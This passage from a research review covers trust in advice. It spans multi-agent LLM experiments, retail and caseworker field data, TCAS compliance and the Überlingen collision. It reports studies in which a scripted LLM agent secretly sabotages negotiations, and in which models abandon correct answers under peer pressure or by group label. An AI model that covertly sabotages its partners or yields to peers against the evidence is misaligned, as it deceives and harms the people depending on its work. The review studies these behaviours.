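Giving models the exact probabilities that a partner was reliable didn't solve the problem. On a subset of the scenarios, this information corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight errors but led to five new ones. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

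### A saboteur at the negotiating table

The scripted partner in the escape room was unreliable but not hostile. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiations among five parties, one of which secretly wanted no agreement. The parties, such as a city transport department, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety body, had to settle five issues with four options each. Each party privately scored the options and had a minimum score below which it preferred no deal.

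The parties took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted on it. A deal needed the support of four of the five parties, including its proposer, so the honest parties could pass one without the saboteur only if all four of them agreed. Each game had at most 15 rounds. Of the 1,024 possible deals, between seven and ten were acceptable to all four honest parties. The same parties played 20 games in a row and carried only their trust scores from one game to the next.

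After each game, every agent scored the others in one of three ways:

- It counted their good and bad actions, and a version of the beta reputation rule turned the counts into a score.
- It followed a rubric with five measures, such as how often a party cast a decisive vote against a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated reasons.
- It chose its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 percent of assessments by the fifth game. The best method for Gemini was using its own criteria, and the best for Grok was the rubric. The beta rule came second for both.

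Identifying the saboteur didn't reliably produce more agreements. The next table shows how often games ended in a deal in a second setting, where one honest party bargained hard and the other three were keener to settle. *Guidance* means the agents received instructions on how to use the scores when they proposed and voted.

| What the agents received | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 36.5% | 45.5% |
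| Scores based on their own criteria, no guidance | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 31.0% | 49.0% |
| Guidance, with random scores | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| Guidance, with scores based on their own criteria | 52.5% | 68.5% |

Grok's agreement rate rose 23 points, but only with guidance. Two controls tested whether the guidance alone could have caused this. In one, every score was 0.5, so the agents had guidance but no information about whom to trust. In the other, the scores varied randomly and were unrelated to who the saboteur was. Neither control clearly changed the agreement rate, so the gain seems to require informative scores as well as guidance. However, Grok's rate was 10 points higher with random scores than with no scores. That difference could be chance, but the remaining 13 points are a safer estimate of what the information itself added.

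The conclusion that agents need instructions fits Grok better than Gemini. Gemini's rate was 12 points higher with scores alone, though this increase was not statistically clear, and adding instructions helped little. In the main setting, where two parties bargained hard, no form of trust clearly helped Gemini, while Grok gained up to 12 points.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the *trust-agreement gap*:

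trust-agreement gap = highest agreement rate the same model could reach with the same trust scores − actual agreement rate

Nobody can test every possible instruction to find the highest rate, but any instruction that raises the rate shows that the gap is at least as large as the increase. The researchers therefore saved the scores that Grok had formed without guidance and replayed the games with guidance added. With scores from the beta rule, the agreement rate rose from 35.5 to 66.0 percent, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. The rate was only slightly higher, at 68.5 percent, with scores that Grok formed under guidance, which shows that the earlier scores already contained enough information and Grok had failed to use it. But part of the 30.5-point gain only made up for an earlier loss, because 35.5 percent was 10 points below Grok's rate with no scores at all.

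### Distrust that blocks deals and distrust that helps them

In the negotiations, distrust sometimes blocked acceptable deals. Agents voted for 46 to 58 percent of the offers that met their own minimum when they trusted the proposer, but only 18 to 42 percent when they distrusted it. One agent rejected a deal worth 77 points to it, although ending without a deal was worth only 67, and gave its low trust in the proposer as a reason. Trust should have mattered little here, because each agent knew exactly what a deal was worth to it. Rejecting an acceptable offer could still make sense if a better one was likely. Also, most of the distrusted offers came from the saboteur, which had reason to propose deals that another agent would refuse.

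Many negotiations failed for a different reason. In the main setting, about 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included a deal that all four honest parties could have accepted, but one of them, a hard bargainer, rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but hardly ever recognized that the saboteur's no vote made its own vote decisive. Some agents reasoned that the deal would fail whatever they did because the saboteur would vote no.

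Distrusting the right party helped when agents drew the right conclusion from it. Proposers who expected the saboteur to refuse could design a deal for the other four. Of the proposals the researchers classified, at most 13 percent were such deals when agents had no trust scores, compared with 41 to 52 percent when they had scores and guidance. Distrusting the right party also led to faster decisions in the setting with one hard bargainer, where Grok's successful negotiations took 8.9 rounds instead of 10.7.

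The models behind these results had room to improve. Without trust scores, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5 percent of the main games and almost never accepted a deal below its minimum. All five parties in those games ran on the same model, so the agreement rate may be high because DeepSeek was a weak saboteur. Still, agents evidently don't need explicit trust scores to agree.

Teams can also fail to use what they know about a teammate's expertise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On five standard AI tests, the teams scored 6 to 41 percent below their best member, and telling them who the expert was didn't close the gap. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to look for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone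 else's, which also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the team.

### Following peers who are wrong

An agent that accepts its teammates' answers too easily can spread their mistakes through the team. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 models questions from three tests, then told each model that several peers all disagreed with its answer. The peers were scripted. The table shows how often models switched to the peers' answer.

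| Test | Model right, peers wrong | Model wrong, peers right |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (difficult science, multiple choice) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

The models gave up many right answers, but following their peers was often reasonable. On SimpleQA, models working alone were right only 9.4 percent of the time. A model with that record should usually defer to a group whose members agree, unless it has reason to think the group is even less accurate. The experiment shows the harm of deferring by selecting the few questions that the model happened to get right.

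Telling models to stand firm made them reject good advice as well as bad. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions. The strongest, to reflect before answering, raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Bo, Wan and Anderson's warnings to people had a similar weakness. Reasoning step by step worked better, but only on subjects such as mathematics, where a model could work out the answer for itself and so had the evidence of its own that an agent needs to tell a good peer from a bad one. On those subjects, it raised the share of right answers that models kept from 70.7 to 77.9 percent and the share of corrections they accepted from 62.9 to 72.5 percent.

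Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from four smaller models. When three peers gave the right answer and three others each gave a different wrong one, models abandoned 15.6 percent of their right answers and corrected 32.7 percent of their wrong ones. Models abandoned 62.9 percent of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong ones when all six were right. Harm therefore rose more than correction, but the split group already favoured the right answer, which left less room for further correction and more for harm. The two rates with unanimous peers are much closer together than the two increases, and Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were easier to correct than to mislead on all three tests.

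Agents may also decide whom to follow for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Models adopted it in 13.3 percent of cases when nobody had a group label. When the researchers assigned everyone to a blue or a green group, without explanation, models adopted the answer in 16.4 percent of cases if the peers were in their own group and 4.2 percent if they were in the other. The answer was wrong, so models were right to reject it, but group colour is unrelated to accuracy and would presumably lead them to reject correct answers too. Most of the group effects disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

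### Learning from a peer's record

A record of past performance is a better basis for trust than a group label, but models don't always use it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with two peers. Over five earlier rounds, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. To test whether the models used this record, the researchers swapped the peers' roles in the final test, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by at most about 5 percentage points, so the models mostly judged the current answers and gave little weight to their source. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50 percent.

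The researchers split the task in two. The model first received only the peers' record and described how reliable each peer was. It then received the new question, the peers' answers and its own description. During training, the model also earned a reward for naming the more reliable peer. When peers gave answers without reasoning, the method raised accuracy from 73.0 to 81.1 percent in mathematics and from 75.7 to 89.2 percent in programming. But when models received everything at once, the same reward reduced accuracy in mathematics to 62.2 percent, because they learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

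Larger models benefited without extra training, especially when three of four peers gave deliberately misleading answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score on GPQA rose from 90 to 100 percent, but that is only four more correct answers on a 40-question test. This version also favours trusting a peer's record because one peer was always right.

Using a peer's record makes a model more vulnerable to changes in that peer. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles again, this time with models that used the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that more trust between agents can also increase security risks, because agents that trust one another tend to share more information than the task requires.

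## Records from working systems: how often people follow the advice

Companies and aviation authorities record how people respond to advice in their ordinary work, where a bad decision can lose money or endanger passengers. These records can cover far more decisions than a laboratory experiment. But they rarely include the reason for an override, and people override advice for many reasons besides distrust.

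### Clearance prices at Zara

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion retailer Zara sells off its remaining stock over 10 to 12 weeks. Each week, one manager per country decides which prices to cut. Managers used to work from a report that showed how long the stock would last at the current rate of sales. They usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale, or if the cut would merge two price groups and leave them with fewer prices to set.

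In 2008 Zara adopted software that forecasts demand and works out which prices would bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision to the managers. Zara expected them to follow the recommendations because their bonuses rose with revenue. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven sales and found that managers often didn't follow the recommendations. The table shows what they did in the autumn-winter sale of 2010.

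| | Followed the recommended price | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Countries with franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was 19.9 percent.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call users' lack of trust a major obstacle for such tools, but they didn't measure it, and their evidence points mainly to habit. Managers overrode the software more often when stock would take longer to sell, by about one percentage point for each extra week, as they would have done under their old rule of thumb. General distrust of the software wouldn't explain this pattern, though managers might have specifically distrusted its advice to leave slow-selling clothes at full price.

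Each extra price to set within a product group raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points in countries with Zara's own stores and lowered it by 1.5 points in countries with franchises. The franchise managers followed the software less overall, but they seem to have relied on it more when they had more prices to set.

The figures for following the software probably overstate how much managers relied on it, because some would have chosen the recommended price anyway.

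Zara tried to get managers to follow the software's advice more often by changing what it showed them. In 2011 it began showing them the measure the software was maximising, clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchises then rose by about 9.5 points compared with countries where Zara owned the stores.

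Neither change was meant to improve the recommendations, which suggests that many overrides had little to do with doubts about the software's quality. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers paid too much attention to unsold stock and too little to revenue, and that they could interpret the revenue figure only when they had something to compare it with. But the comparison may also have built trust, if managers saw their revenue improve after following the software's recommendations.

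The evidence for the new screen's effect is fairly weak. Zara changed the screens for everyone at once, so the researchers had to use managers of company-owned stores, who had helped design the changes, as a comparison group. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least before the second change, and fell by 4.7 among those who had followed it most. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because people with unusually low or high scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, but it wouldn't explain why the average rose.

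Revenue also improved overall as adherence increased, but other factors at the fashion company may have contributed over the three years. Even after both changes, managers followed less than 70 percent of the recommendations on average.

### Overrides that help and overrides that cost money

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured the cost of overrides more directly, at a car parts retailer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, report that merchants overrode 71.24 percent of the recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The overrides increased profits on products with growing sales but reduced them on products in decline.

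A likely explanation is that the software had little sales history for the growing products. A merchant might know, for example, that a popular car was about to reach the age when a certain part wears out. The software had years of data on declining products, so merchants had less to add. The retailer might have done better by letting merchants override only the recommendations for growing products.

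This is some of the best evidence that overrides can make decisions worse, because it is based on real profits. But it supports the outcome claim only if distrust caused the overrides, and the records would look the same if the merchants had simply thought they had extra information.

Workers can overrule software for different reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and colleagues (2022) of software that recommended a box size for each order in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The software did not account for goods that fold or compress, and some workers corrected this flaw by using smaller boxes than it recommended. Others switched to larger boxes, perhaps because these took less effort to pack, so their goal may have differed from the company's. The researchers then changed the recommendations for orders that workers were more likely than not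 to overrule. This reduced overrides by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

People may also override advice because they can see how the system produced it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, using one model whose workings employees could inspect and one they could not. Employees were more likely to accept advice from the model they couldn't inspect, which MIT Sloan attributes to its being harder to question.

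People who can see how a system works may accept its advice less often because they can find a specific step to disagree with. An employee who notices that a sales forecast ignores next week's public holiday may reject that forecast and still think well of the model. Lee and See's theory might suggest that acceptance would rise instead, since understanding how a system works is one of their three foundations of trust. Lower acceptance is a problem only if people's objections are usually wrong.

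### Believing a prediction and using it differently

People can also accept what a system tells them and then act against its purpose. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where an algorithm predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would be unemployed. The employment service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more help.

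The main analysis covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. After a first meeting, the caseworker recorded information about the job seeker and estimated how long the person would take to find work. The algorithm made a prediction for every job seeker, but caseworkers saw it for only a randomly chosen half.

The caseworkers revised their own estimates in response to the predictions, but they put more effort into the people who were already likely to find work quickly. When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. Those job seekers left unemployment sooner, and their later wages were no different. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

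When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not put more effort into the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This suggests that they don't simply prefer easy cases, which make their results look good. Arni and Körtner think the prediction changed what caseworkers could be blamed for. Suppose the algorithm predicts 60 days of unemployment for one person and 300 for another, and both are still unemployed after 100. A supervisor who sees the predictions may ask what went wrong in the first case, but has no reason to ask about the second. The caseworker can therefore protect her reputation by concentrating on the first person.

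This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not vary how closely supervisors watched. It is at least plausible in this setting. In a survey of Swiss employment offices, 23 percent of caseworkers had written performance targets, and another 57 percent had no formal targets but discussed performance measures with their supervisors.

Fear of blame can also make people follow advice. Arni and Körtner cite Albright (2023), who found that judges making bail decisions follow an algorithm's recommendations partly because this protects them if a defendant reoffends. A judge can do that without trusting the algorithm. The Swiss caseworkers came closer to trusting theirs, but trust did not lead them to act as the employment service intended.

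### How a collision warning works

Pilots have much less time to consider advice than shop managers or caseworkers do. In the cockpit, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals. It uses fixed rules rather than a modern AI model, but pilots face the same decision about whether to act on a machine's recommendation.

TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the pilots to another aircraft. If it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, or RA, which is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or avoid certain vertical speeds. When both aircraft receive an RA, the two systems coordinate them so that, for example, one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite of the RA may fly towards the other aircraft, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen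 in Germany.

Under the international standard, pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, reverse or relax its instruction. Pilots rarely have time to verify the advice, and few have much experience of receiving it. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, found one resolution advisory for every 6,567 flight hours in European radar data. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Most of a pilot's trust in TCAS must therefore come from training and reputation rather than from seeing it succeed.

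In theory, pilots shouldn't need much trust in a resolution advisory (RA) to follow it, because their procedures tell them to. Radar records show how often they do.

### What the radar data show

The European air safety organisation Eurocontrol collected 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transponders send a message to the ground when TCAS issues an RA, so researchers could compare each instruction with what the aircraft did next.

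Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, found 1,176 first resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted at least eight seconds. They could score 1,032 of them, since the messages for the rest lacked the necessary details. At eight seconds, pilots had followed 38 percent correctly. The response was too weak in 24 percent of cases and excessive in 4 percent, and in 34 percent the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one required.

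The last figure sounds as if a third of pilots defied the system, but it depends heavily on the method. Most RAs were instructions to level off, and these accounted for 315 of the 348 cases that the researchers scored as opposite. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when it receives such an instruction. The pilot reacts after exactly five seconds and then reduces the climb at the standard rate, by about 483 feet per minute each second. Eight seconds after the RA, the aircraft is still climbing at

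2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 feet per minute

and it becomes level only after a little more than nine seconds. A method that looks only at the vertical speed after eight seconds marks this pilot down for a perfectly standard response.

After receiving comments on their first results, the researchers added a second method. It accounts for the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began, allows the pilot five seconds to react, and then checks whether the speed changed as fast as expected under the standard. The pilot in the example would pass. The table compares the two methods, and its 12-second figures cover only RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds.

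| | First method, 8 seconds | First method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Measured by the first method, pilots followed the advice much more after 12 seconds than after eight, but the second method, which already allowed them time to react, showed no improvement. Much of the apparent disobedience was therefore probably delay. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may count too many moves opposite to the advice, and say that onboard recordings may be needed to decide which method is better. Radar updates only every four seconds, and the software that processes its data partly estimates an aircraft's altitude and vertical speed.

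Pilots still complied poorly with instructions to climb or descend by both methods, correctly following between 14 and 34 percent, depending on the method and the time allowed. By the second method, pilots in level flight did worst, following only two of 38 such instructions and making no measurable response to 24.

Some evidence suggests that these failures matter. The researchers looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. By the first method, pilots who correctly followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet. The gap was 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when it was opposite to the instruction. But these averages come from only four, twelve and two encounters, respectively. The researchers may also have excluded some of the most successful responses,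 because they left out aircraft that ended up more than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

### Why pilots might not comply

Eurocontrol's radar study did not investigate why pilots ignored RAs. Being able to see the other aircraft, a common explanation, clearly isn't the only reason. Pilots can see other aircraft more easily at low altitude, but by the first method, they followed only 14 percent of climb instructions issued above 29,000 feet, compared with 27 percent below 3,000 feet. The comparison is rough because there were just 11 cases below 3,000 feet.

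Another problem with instructions to level off is that many turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose one aircraft is climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another. Air traffic control has separated them correctly, and the first pilot intends to level off in time. TCAS calculates the danger from the aircraft's speeds, so it may warn of a collision that would never have happened. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often delay their response until they reach their assigned altitude.

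Such a pilot might trust TCAS in a real emergency and still believe that this particular warning is false. The average results seem to support the pilot's judgment, since aircraft that delayed levelling off often kept a safe distance anyway. But the pilot can't be sure that the other aircraft will stay at its assigned altitude, and a wrong guess could kill hundreds of people.

Surveying pilots can reveal why crews don't follow resolution advisories (RAs), which radar data can't show. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* received 3,800 responses on this question from pilots in 90 countries. Earlier estimates of how often crews didn't follow RAs ranged from 1 to 35 percent. The survey was voluntary, so pilots with an experience to report may have been more likely to answer.

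Even switching a system off is weak evidence of distrust. In 14 days of the same radar data, covering 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights on which TCAS was set to give traffic advisories but no RAs. They believe that most of these crews had selected this mode by mistake.

Engineers can also improve compliance without changing how pilots feel about the system. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends two functions. One makes aircraft approach their assigned altitude more gently, which prevents many unnecessary warnings and should give pilots fewer reasons for distrust. The other lets the autopilot carry out the manoeuvre, so a late or weak response from the pilot matters less.

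### Distrust that never gets tested

Records that follow the same people for years could show whether they learn to trust good advice. In Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's simplest analysis, adherence was 1.3 points higher for each additional sale in which a country's manager had used Zara's software. Their more detailed analyses give very different figures, so the effect of experience is uncertain.

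People learn little from experience if they never find out what would have happened had they followed the advice. At Zara, a manager who rejected a price could see the software's forecast for it, but not how much money it would have made. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical study of this problem by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023). In that study, a person learns how well a machine performs only when she acts, for example by taking a biopsy. Under some conditions, even a perfectly rational person may overrule the machine for ever without learning how good it is.

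A simplified example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a doctor follows an AI's advice to take a biopsy only while her trust in it is at least 0.50, and learns whether the advice was right only if she follows it. By the beta reputation rule, she starts at exactly 0.50. If the first biopsy finds nothing, her trust falls to 0.33. She stops following the AI, receives no more evidence about it and never changes her mind. If the first biopsy confirms the AI's advice, she continues until failures outnumber successes. For an AI that is right with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half, the chance that this ever happens is

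(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the chance that such a doctor will eventually reject it for good is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 43 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the chance is still 11 percent. A hospital could prevent this by finding out later which patients who did not have a biopsy turned out to be ill, so that the doctor's trust could recover even while she was rejecting the advice.

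### Advice for people who follow only part of it

Most proposed solutions to overrides are ways to get people to follow more advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead ask what a system should recommend when people are likely to follow only some of its advice. Designers usually choose the recommendations that would work best if people followed all of them. When decisions build on one another, following only some of those recommendations can do harm.

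In their model, a person has an existing way of making decisions, called the *baseline policy*, and receives recommendations from an algorithm. The *adherence level*, *θ*, is the share of the time that she follows them:

what she does = *θ* × the recommended policy + (1 − *θ*) × the baseline policy

Their main example can be turned into a story about a doctor who chooses a treatment and later decides how to continue it. The familiar treatment is worth 50 points to the patient. A new treatment is worth 55 if the doctor manages it correctly afterwards, but it does harm, worth −45, if she falls back on her old habits. The algorithm recommends the new treatment and then the correct way to manage it. At each of the two steps, the doctor follows the recommendation with probability *θ*. The patient's expected benefit is

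(1 − *θ*) × 50 + *θ* × [*θ* × 55 − (1 − *θ*) × 45]

| Share of advice the doctor follows | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 |
| 50% | 27.5 |
| 90% | 45.5 |
| 95% | 50.0 |
| 100% | 55.0 |

A doctor who follows half of the advice does much worse than one who ignores all of it, because she often starts the new treatment and then mismanages it. Even if she follows 90 percent of the advice, she does worse than she would without the algorithm. Unless she follows more than 95 percent, the algorithm should recommend the familiar treatment, even though the new one is better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call recommendations *adherence-aware* when they account for how often people follow them.

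They prove that at any adherence level between 0 and 100 percent, following the ideal advice only part of the time can be worse than the baseline by any amount, depending on the problem. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, a person whose only error was to give the AI too little weight could never do worse by seeing its advice. That result concerned a single decision, whereas here the first decision determines which mistakes are possible later.

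Partial adherence can also help. If both the algorithm and the person make mistakes, a mixture of their decisions may be better than either alone. In this model, though, a mixture can't be better if one of them already makes the best possible decisions.

The basic model uses a single adherence level for every situation and does not account for why people depart from the advice. Zara's managers, for instance, were more likely to depart from it when they had a lot of stock left. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also offer versions in which adherence varies with the situation or the recommendation, or in which the designer is unsure of it. The change to Alibaba's box recommendations applied the same idea more simply, by adjusting the advice where workers were likely to reject it.

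A designer who treats adherence as fixed may also help keep it low. If the algorithm recommends the familiar treatment because the doctor rarely follows advice, she never sees its advice on the new treatment succeed. Her distrust goes untested, just as it does when she rejects the advice herself. A hospital could instead train her to manage the new treatment first, so that falling back on habit at the second step would no longer harm the patient.

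## Accident investigations: conflicting advice and ignored warnings

Radar data show what an aircraft did after a warning, and cockpit recorders capture what its pilots said to one another. After the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, the recorders let investigators follow both crews' decisions almost second by second.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

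*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes a controller working alone at two screens before two aircraft collided. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him. He was busy with a delayed Airbus and told the Tupolev to descend about a minute too late to keep the required distance between the two aircraft that collided.

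| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
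| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the first two TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

The controller's advice would probably have worked too, if both crews had relied on it alone. He had not told the Boeing to descend, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

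### Distrust, deference or missing rules

When TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb, its copilot said so. The captain, an instructor and the airline's chief pilot, answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second instruction ended the discussion. Seconds before the collision, the copilot again pointed out the instruction to climb.

The BFU gives three possible reasons for the captain's choice, and could not decide between them:

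- He expected a great deal of air traffic control and was not inclined to question it.
- He had reservations about TCAS and about whether it entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction.
- He did not know TCAS well enough to realise that it normally gives the other aircraft a complementary instruction.

Only the reservations would count as distrust, and they may have concerned the system's authority more than its accuracy. The crew had discussed the other aircraft on the TCAS display for well over a minute and used the display to judge its altitude. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew had little experience on which to base trust or distrust. The captain had made only four flights abroad with TCAS that year, and none of the pilots had practised with it in a simulator. According to the airline, none had ever received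 a real TCAS warning.

There is better evidence of deference to a human adviser. The controller spoke first, sounded urgent and gave crossing traffic as his reason. He later added that this traffic was at 36,000 feet, although the Boeing had already started to descend. In the appendices to the BFU's report (2004), Russia argues that the crew could not follow TCAS after that, because they were already below 36,000 feet and believed the other aircraft was above them. This may explain why they kept descending, but not why they began, since the controller gave the altitude about sixteen seconds after TCAS's first instruction to climb. There was also deference inside the cockpit, where the only person who spoke up for TCAS had no official duties on the flight and was questioning the chief pilot.

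The unclear rules best explain why two experienced crews responded differently. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one, but another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow it when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the global rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". Its warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The Boeing's crew had trained on clearer American guidance. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that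 both crews followed the procedures they had learned.

This accident is poor evidence for the claim that people can't act on advice without trust, because neither crew hesitated for long. The Tupolev's crew began to descend before the controller had finished speaking, and the Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after TCAS instructed him to descend. If the Tupolev's captain did doubt TCAS, he still acted, following the controller instead.

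The crews had no shared rule about which adviser took priority. A pilot's safest choice depends on what the other pilot will do, so even a pilot who thinks TCAS is perfect needs to expect the other crew to obey it. A pilot who doubts TCAS should still avoid doing the opposite of what it advises, because the other crew may be following it. A shared rule can coordinate crews even if some trust TCAS more than others.

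The BFU explains that the designers of TCAS limited when it can reverse an instruction, to keep the system trustworthy. Those limits may have made it less effective in this accident. One condition for a reversal was a vertical gap of more than 100 feet in the new direction, but these two aircraft descended almost level with each other, and TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

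### The near-collision of 2001 and the new rule

Almost the same conflict had arisen seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. According to Fullbrook (2002), TCAS instructed the crew of a Boeing 747 to climb, but they continued the descent that air traffic control had cleared, while the crew of a DC-10 followed a TCAS instruction to descend. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* reports that the 747's last-moment manoeuvre injured 100 people on board.

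Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* reports that the 747's captain, who survived, thought climbing could be more dangerous because the engines lacked thrust and the aircraft might stall. He doubted that his aircraft could safely follow the TCAS instruction, which is different from doubting that the TCAS assessment of the traffic was correct.

The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes the investigators' interim report, published a year before Überlingen, which called for a study of how pilots react to collision warnings. The final report, in July 2002, asked ICAO to give TCAS precedence over controllers, and Germany's investigators made a similar recommendation that October. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

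Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported Eurocontrol's position that TCAS takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. With this rule, pilots know which instruction to follow, but it can't make them respond quickly or strongly enough, as the later radar data showed. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in Eurocontrol's ACAS II Bulletin, still gives following the TCAS instruction as the most important lesson.

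### Alarms that people switch off

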